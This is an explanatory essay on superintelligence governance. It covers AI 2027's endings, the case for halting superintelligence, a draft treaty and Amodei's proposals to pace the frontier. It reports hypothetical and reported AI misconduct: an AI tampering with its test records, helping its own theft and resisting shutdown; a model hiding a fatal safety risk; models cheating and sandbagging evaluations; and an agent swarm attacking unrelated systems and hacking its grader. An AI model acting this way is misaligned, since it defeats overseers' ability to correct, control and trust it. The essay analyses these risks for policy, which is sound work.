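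In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers and trains Safer-1, a model that reasons in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December the company has lost its lead. Meanwhile, the President merges the American projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Safer-2, in January 2028, is both readable and aligned, and Safer-4, in April, is a superintelligence. China's AI is misaligned and offers Safer-4 a secret deal, under which the Chinese AI would betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The Americans know about the secret deal when they accept its public version, a treaty.

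In the slowdown ending, people survive and become rich, but a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials controls the superintelligence, and things go well largely because its members choose to use their power decently. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. The committee votes on the pace of development, never on whether to build superintelligence, but its vote ends up settling what goals the AI has and who controls it.

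### What has to be true

Each path depends on assumptions that the vote doesn't affect, including that one company is well ahead. OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind it, so one committee can decide for the whole country. According to Lifland, OpenAI seemed to have a clear lead when the team began writing in early 2024, and by the time the race looked closer, changing that assumption would have meant rewriting everything. He thinks a closer race could be better or worse. Companies that distrust each other might cut more corners, but the public would see new capabilities sooner, and several centres of power could restrain each other, unless the government picked a favourite.

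The two-month lead over China matters just as much. Slowing down would give up a lead that short, which is the main argument for racing. The slowdown ending only works because OpenBrain can make up for the lost lead with five times DeepCent's computing power, and because alignment takes about three months to solve. Lifland and his colleagues tried for some time to write a good ending in which alignment took much longer, but could not come up with international politics they found believable. That failure may be the exercise's most useful result, because it suggests that, whichever way the committee votes, a good outcome depends on alignment being fairly easy, on a longer lead or on an agreement with China.

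The last big assumption is that Agent-4 never tries to escape. Lifland argues that the leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an AI that escaped would soon fall behind those that stayed. An AI that stays can also design its successor and advise the government. He grants that this reasoning fails for an AI that expects no influence over its successor. Agent-4 is in roughly that position in the slowdown ending once the committee turns against it, yet it still waits to be switched off.

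Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, also asked why Agent-4 manages alignment at more or less the first attempt if it is so hard for people. Lifland answered that Agent-4 puts at least a thousand times as much thought into it as the human researchers could. He also suggested that an AI might only need to pass on the goals it already has, which could be easier than giving an AI new ones. Filan pointed out that Agent-5 has a different goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Lifland agreed that his second answer probably didn't apply to this story.

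### Three companies and an AI that resists

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant that changes two of these assumptions. In it, OpenBrain has two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down.

In this scenario, an early and public warning comes in the spring of 2027, when a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software to make it run faster, and four patients die. The company's researchers find that the model had identified the risk but not reported it. NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of its computing power that goes to safety, and later merges with Elaris. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model to test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous because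 Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but they are bad enough that the White House shuts Agent-4 down.

By then this makes little difference. Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and it has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. In China, the copy allies with DeepCent's AI and, before DeepCent freezes it too, sends more copies to data centres around the world. The American officials make roughly the right decision reasonably quickly, but the time when it would have worked had passed without their noticing.

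Competition helps in one way, because a rival company can supply an AI that has no stake in covering for Agent-4, whereas OpenBrain had to rely on its own weaker models. The variant makes several other changes, including somewhat easier alignment and a more competent government, so comparing the two stories doesn't show how much of the difference comes from having three companies.

### The forecast so far

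*AI 2027*'s events for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends, so they are fairly easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly beat the forecast. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, but the leading American company was zero to two months ahead of its American rivals instead of the predicted three to nine.

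The AI Futures Project graded itself again in mid-2026 and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. It counted one clear miss. In the story, Chinese leaders have begun merging their country's AI projects by then, but the group saw no sign of this. Its largest numerical error was in how much the public cares about AI, though it suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. The error matters for the branch point because public pressure is one of the main reasons the committee votes to slow down in the better ending.

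By December 2026, AI was still behind the story's schedule. At the predicted speed, models would by then have completed, with 80% reliability, coding tasks that take a skilled person about three working weeks. METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models completed tasks that take a person up to 27 hours about half the time, though on a newer and harder set of tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all still competing for the lead, so Veld's variant describes the industry better than the original does.

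At 75% of the predicted pace, the committee's vote would move from October 2027 to about August 2028, which is still inside Kaplan's window. The forecasters pushed their dates later during 2025. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

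Forecasters at FutureSearch, who adapted the group's models before publication, expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. They found the story far-fetched at the time, but one of them wrote a year later that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

None of this tests the vote itself, which is still in the future. The group warned from the start that its forecast was much less certain after 2026, because AI-driven research would then start to compound. Its newer forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they estimate when people might face the decision if no one chooses to slow down.

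### What a single vote hides

Detailed stories are unlikely to come true. If a story contains ten independent details and each has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is under 3%. Lifland accepts this, and put the chance that an AI would end up with the particular goals Agent-4 has in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%. He defends the detail on the grounds that people can dispute a specific point in a concrete story, which is hard to do with a vague warning.

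Choosing the most likely event at every step wouldn't help either. Suppose a major shock has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has a 60% chance of happening at least once in thirty months. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

The bigger problem is that the fork makes one vote look more decisive than it is, even within the story. OpenBrain had already let its AIs reason in a form that nobody could read, and had put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. The race ending also includes a second chance in November 2027, when China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but the President refuses because America is winning. December, two months after the vote, is the last month in which people have any plausible chance of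 keeping control.

Capoccia and Kelemen recommend testing for a critical juncture by changing one decision that nearly went the other way, and a 6–4 vote is a good candidate. But the good ending also depends on researchers solving alignment within about three months. If that took three years, the committee could vote to slow down and still lose control. A reader who compares the endings may therefore attribute to the vote an outcome that was partly luck.

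The writers did not mean the slowdown ending as advice. They prefer the vote to slow down but reject many of the other choices in both endings. In July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Vice President JD Vance, who might have to make such a decision, has read *AI 2027*.

### Ten endings instead of two

Scenario writers can avoid making a single fork look decisive by including many. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The think tank built them using morphological analysis, which systematically combines the possible values of uncertain factors. The two main factors are whether AI-automated research leads to rapid progress, and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI.

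In the slowest scenario, Plateau, companies run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, stakes everything on a training run five times larger than any before. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors flee, and people spend a fairly pleasant few years getting used to cheap and useful AI. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases the weights of a similar model. By December a research collective has broken through that model's safeguards, and nobody can stop the wave of automated hacking that follows.

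In Plateau, FrontierAI chooses to start the run, but the scenario forks on whether the run works, which depends on the technology and not on anyone's decision. The rival's later decision to publish its weights affects the outcome far more, yet the governments that could have stopped it see open models as a lifeline for their public services. In Big AI, another of the five scenarios, a few firms gradually come to control the AI that people use for almost everything. In the worse of its two endings, these firms are too powerful for governments to challenge.

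The Centre wants policymakers to test a policy against all ten endings and keep what works in most of them. This suits people who don't know which future they are in, and it gives proper weight to slow progress, which *AI 2027* leaves out. METR found in November that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. This makes Plateau look less likely than it did in 2025, since progress in that scenario has levelled off by late 2026. But ten short endings cannot describe any one decision in as much detail as *AI 2027* does, including who is present, what evidence they have and what they would lose by stopping.

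## The case for stopping before superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, the committee votes when Agent-4 is already helping to run the company. Advocates of stopping before superintelligence want people to decide earlier, before any AI can resist the decision.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the first well-known statement of this view in an essay for Wired (2000). He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and he grouped them with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, a germ or robot that reproduces could spread around the world after a single accident.

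Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which means giving up the technologies that are too dangerous, and with them the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He thought defences would come too late and could be as dangerous as the things they defended against. He warned that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching". It gave him hope that America had given up biological weapons unilaterally, but he expected relinquishment to be harder to verify than nuclear arms control. Companies develop these technologies to sell them, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from ordinary business, and people would lose some privacy.

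The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Joy was too early about nanotechnology. He thought a breakthrough to machines that assemble things molecule by molecule was quite likely by 2020, but nobody has built one. His date for intelligent machines looks much more accurate. Today's advocates of stopping mostly want to give up only one technology, superintelligence, and they can measure the computing power needed to build it.

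### No control and no second try

A modern AI system's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights until the system scores well, rather than from rules engineers write line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that nobody can set these weights by hand to give a system a chosen goal, or predict with any certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. Developers concede much of this. According to Olson's *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Companies also cannot reliably stop their models from cheating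 on tasks or lying to users, and controlling a superintelligence is presumably harder.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people could not stay in control even of a superintelligence that started out obedient. He compares the task to running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster, and adds that a superintelligence would do things the person in charge could not understand. He also likens that person to a fern controlling General Motors. Aguirre cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory that says, roughly, that a controller needs as many knobs as the system has ways to vary.

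Aguirre thinks this is close to a mathematical fact, which seems too strong. People might be able to keep a system within certain limits without controlling everything it does, and he allows that a very different kind of AI might have provable safety properties.

The companies plan for each generation of AI to help align the next. In Aguirre's version, the fern charms a first-grader into looking after it, the first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every handover seems to work, but the company ends up caring about the fern only as much as its executives happen to. Scher and colleagues object more precisely that early AGIs may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and that any that are good enough may already be dangerous. The plan needs a level of ability high enough to solve alignment quickly but too low to be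 dangerous. They doubt that anyone should bet on finding that level, though they do not show that it doesn't exist.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, would lead to human extinction. Their claim does not rule out that people could one day build a superintelligence safely in some other way.

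The argument depends largely on its second step, that people could not correct a failure. Engineers normally learn from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. They think the hardest problems will appear only once AI is too capable for people to recover from a mistake. If they are right, Yann LeCun is wrong to expect that countermeasures will follow each breakthrough.

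The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that testing models before release doesn't solve the problem either. No set of tests can cover every situation a model will face. A model that recognises a test can also hide its abilities, so the results are reliable only if the model is already trustworthy.

One can support stopping without being as confident of catastrophe as Yudkowsky and Soares. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of relying on such calculations when probabilities are tiny.

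He also discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of AI causing extinction that the person would accept. Aaronson's is 2%. If companies accepted a 2% risk with each new model, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. This calculation assumes that every release carries a separate, equal risk, but many releases are small steps from models that have already proved harmless. Still, it shows why a company needs to consider the cumulative risk as well as whether its next model is safe enough.

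### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He wants to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He defines AGI as a system that can act without supervision, take on a wide range of tasks, and match or beat human experts at them.

Systems that lack one of these properties are easier to manage. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. A brilliant system that only answers questions leaves people to act on the answers, and a general-purpose assistant with modest abilities can't do much harm. A system with all three can replace a person altogether and pursue its goals by means nobody chose. Aguirre expects it to seek power and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

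Aguirre argues that obedient AGI would also be dangerous, because of the race to get it. The race could end in an agreement, in victory for one side, in the destruction of everyone's ability to continue, or in several parties reaching superintelligence together. To win, a country would have to reach superintelligence first and stop all the others. Its rivals, some with nuclear weapons, would see this coming and have a strong motive to attack, much as the two sides do in de Garis's artilect war.

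In March 2025, Aguirre proposed limiting computation to prevent superintelligence. No AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ operations in total, including those used in training, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together running at that speed, would reach the total limit in just under four months. At the time of the proposal, no system had needed that many operations.

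Aguirre admits computation is only a rough guide to what a system can do, so for AGI he relies more on the law. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the permitted computation. Later, regulators would have to approve a safety plan before anyone trained an AGI, and before releasing it the developer would have to guarantee that people could control it and switch it off.

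Nobody could sue after human extinction, so liability would have to work by deterring developers beforehand. Joy's essay in Wired cites an argument that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop a technology that might do so. Aguirre hopes liability will have roughly this effect. But it deters only executives who take the danger seriously, and he also wants judges to be able to order a halt.

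We may have already passed the gate to AGI. The best public models are general, match experts at many tasks, and can work through long jobs by themselves. They probably count as strong in all three respects by Aguirre's definitions, so closing this gate now would mean restricting products that people already use.

Limits on computation would be easier to enforce because few companies make advanced chips. One company, ASML, builds the lithography machines used to make them, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Chips could be disabled remotely, as stolen phones can be, if they were designed to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. The time a chip took to answer a signal could also show roughly where it was, since no signal travels faster than light.

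Aguirre answers fears of surveillance by saying that only a few large companies would have to report, and only on how much computing they did. He concedes that governments would gain a lot of control over computing power, and that the limits would have to be lowered as algorithms improved and might eventually stop working.

### Cures without superintelligence

The most obvious objection to stopping is that people would lose the benefits superintelligence could bring, such as cures for diseases. Advocates reply that narrower systems, which Aguirre calls Tool AI, can provide most of them. His best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thinks models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. In *Stop!* (2026), Geoff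 Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, also believes that advanced AI will save lives, but thinks specialised models are enough.

Aguirre admits that some cures would arrive later and calls this "a real cost". He answers that people can wait for superintelligence and still have nearly all its benefits, whereas they could lose everything if an attempt fails. This is true of humanity as a whole, but about 60 million people die each year, and anyone whom a faster cure would have saved gets nothing from its later arrival.

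Tools are also hard to keep separate from AGI. Aguirre notes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable question-answering system might be easy to turn into one that acts. Regulators would therefore have to monitor the tools as well.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues describe how governments might stop before superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The ban would begin at a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Scher and colleagues set it so low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system,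 and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

They would also restrict research, which they call "normally a bad idea". The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate it falls a thousandfold in a little over six years, so a training run at the treaty's limit could then match one that takes 10²⁷ operations today. A single invention can also reduce the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The coalition would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Perhaps tens of thousands of people at most have the skills for the banned research, and governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers.

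The halt is meant to begin before AI can automate AI research. If the halt began that early, Kaplan's question about letting AI train itself would not come up until it ended.

To detect cheating, the coalition would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would need about two years of continuous work to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat would have to hide a much larger cluster. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, which is much more intrusive than the reporting Aguirre proposes.

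Scher and colleagues don't promise that this would catch every violator. The coalition could impose sanctions on violators and then find other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their work, a phrase that could cover sabotage or force. A country that openly left the treaty would still have its chips and might build a superintelligence quickly. Leaders who suspected a secret project would have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. But partial agreements would delay superintelligence only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps two years.

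Enforcement on this scale would give governments powers useful to an authoritarian, including lists of researchers and control of data centres. Scher and colleagues accept this but think continuing development would be worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument depends on superintelligence being on the way. If progress levelled off, as in the Plateau scenario, people would have accepted the surveillance for very little benefit.

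### A ban or a halt

De Garis's Terrans want no one ever to build an artilect, but most real advocates of stopping want a halt that can end. Aguirre would let humanity lift the halt, and even hand control of the world to machines, if people became convinced that the machines would run it better and treat humans well. Under the draft treaty, the conditions for ending the halt might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

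The best-known call for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 public figures signed, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, and tens of thousands of other people have joined them. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

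Headlines such as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the Statement on Superintelligence as a call for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence, but someone can want regulation and still want America to develop it first. Unions, churches and family groups have since backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the demand and would also forbid AI that can improve itself autonomously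 or resist shutdown.

A halt is a permanent ban in practice if nobody can meet the conditions for lifting it. The statement doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree, or how many dissenters would be too many. The draft treaty has a deeper problem, because researchers would build up their record on fairly weak systems, while its drafters expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much stronger ones. If they are right, a good record might not show that the stronger systems are safe. The best solution is probably one that Aguirre favours, which is to build AI whose important properties people can prove mathematically instead of learning them by trial and error. He says that researchers can do this today only for short programs and simple properties.

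### Driving in fog

Amodei and others would rather slow AI development than stop it. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can't see the edge. He wrote that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and that the only sensible thing is to stop the car. *Stop AI Now* uses the same image and allows that there may be no cliff, but argues that if there is one, nobody will see it in time.

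In November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, the waits would delay that point by 84 days. Amodei also wants longer waits, but only if competitors accept them too. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed calls for pacing at the United Nations and asked for practical solutions to go with them.

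The comparison with a car is imperfect because a company that stops, unlike a driver who stops in fog, is still in danger from its competitors' AI. Häggström thinks the company should stop anyway, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever others do. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*, has argued against it. If rivals were close behind, one company's stopping would gain little time, so the strategy depends mostly on whether a leading laboratory shutting down its own research would shock governments into stopping the rest.

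## The case for going on slowly under agreed limits

Supporters of pacing agree with Häggström that AI development is going dangerously fast, but they want to limit its speed rather than halt it. They think the danger depends largely on how people build advanced AI, so for them the decision is how fast to build it and under what conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, as it would be in a roll of the dice. Developers can train and inspect a model more or less carefully, and hold it back if something seems wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

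If Amodei is right, people can replace one decision about whether to build superintelligence with a series of smaller ones about whether the next model is ready. If they got one wrong, they could correct it before the next. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree because they expect the worst problems to appear only when nobody can recover from them. The case for pacing therefore depends on most failures showing up early, in models that people can still control.

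### The employees' letter

The name comes from "Pacing the Frontier", the statement by AI company employees. It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI for a company called Safe Superintelligence.

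They asked for the tools to slow development because they worry about what happens when AI automates AI research while companies are competing intensely. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Axios reported that the day after the statement appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

The open letter from frontier lab employees makes a request modest enough that people who disagree about almost everything else could sign it, so it is better evidence of what the signatories expect than of wider agreement among them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* argues that, whatever one thinks of the request, many people at the leading companies clearly expect automated AI research to speed up soon and are frightened of the result.

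### What changed Amodei's mind

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

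Two things changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading its work.

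Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over much of the internet by turning other people's computers into a network under its control. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He also says similar but less serious incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

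These two developments are much more worrying together than apart. People can tolerate some misbehaviour in weak systems, and they might welcome rapid progress in systems that behaved well. But if badly behaved systems improve rapidly, they could do great harm before researchers learn to fix them.

Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers would spend the time studying today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training goes right and wrong. Outside evaluators would have time to check their work, and the public would have time to discuss how it wants the technology used.

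### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. One is for each leading developer to give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Some bank regulators similarly place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since started working with embedded evaluators.

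Another step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they progress. They would need governments' help, because the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult. The remaining step is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November he outlined a federal law with five principles (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model (one of the most capable models) or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Every frontier company would have to let evaluators work inside the company.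 A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could block a model's training, internal use or release. The power to block internal use matters a great deal for Kaplan's decision, because a company could let a model design its successor without selling the model.

Amodei wants this law to be a minimum. States could mostly pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is generally critical of Anthropic but strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

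### What a waiting period gains

The most concrete proposal is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei points out is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei suggests that a company that has trained a significantly more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a regulator could make the wait much longer. The company could presumably still use the model for other things, including safety research.

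Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Amodei calls an experiment and may extend. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time eleven days earlier.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes other steps Anthropic has taken. The company has postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls the six-week postponement "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

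A simple example shows how much time waiting periods might add. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is six generations of models away and each generation takes 120 days, for a total of 720 days. The time per generation stays the same because each one is harder to build than the last, by just enough to cancel out the better help from AI.

Six waits of 14 days would add the full 84 days that Häggström calculated only if research stopped completely during them. Researchers would carry on with the previous model, so the company would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given it. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the company does two-thirds as much work in a day of waiting as it could have done with the new model, so it loses a third of a day. More generally, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the next generation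 by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Wait per generation | Total days if research stops during waits | Total days if each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Total days if each new model makes research 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| 14 days | 804 | 748 | 776 |
| 60 days | 1,080 | 840 | 960 |
| 90 days | 1,260 | 900 | 1,080 |

The more a new model would speed up research, the more the wait slows progress. This makes the wait useful for slowing recursive self-improvement, because it hardly affects a company whose AI contributes little to research and has the most effect when AI is doing most of the work.

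The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. With 14-day waits, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All these figures are medians and highly uncertain. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would gain only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

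The estimates for the longer waits are generous because they assume companies wait after every small improvement. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count.

Even on these generous assumptions, a 90-day wait gains less than half a year, but Amodei hopes for one or two years. Most of the extra time would have to come from his last principle, the limit on progress across the industry. He would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. A cap is probably easier to enforce, because inspectors can measure computing power, while experts are likely to disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

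### Plan A: a ten-year delay

Lifland and his colleagues want much more time than this. In July 2026 they published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a course they call Plan A. Like *AI 2027*, it tells a story year by year, but as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes American leaders make only good decisions but everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to cheat the United States when they have a reason to.

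In the late 2020s a US president concludes that AI is getting out of hand and proposes joint regulation to China. China has similar fears, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would suit it. According to *Executive summary*, a short guide to the plan, the countries declare their computing power and pause all new training while they negotiate the details. Each government then regulates its own companies but lets the other check what those companies are doing.

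Since neither country trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Inspectors track new and existing chips much as they would under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing ones. The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country use monitoring devices to see what the chips are doing.

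These devices do not exist yet. Alexander thinks developers could have them ready in one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and the devices would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

That leaves 1.5% of the chips. As a worst case, the project assumes China has hidden all of them and is using them to build a dangerous military AI. It calculates that China would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage this way, because the speed of AI research depends heavily on computing power. If the deal started in 2029, a secret Chinese program could succeed sometime after 2039. The plan ends in 2040, so the margin is not wide, and a lot depends on whether inspectors get better at finding hidden chips in the meantime.

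The risk of cheating is one reason not to wait longer. Another is that arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Also, as chips and algorithms improve, someone could eventually train a dangerous AI on a few scattered computers that no inspector could find.

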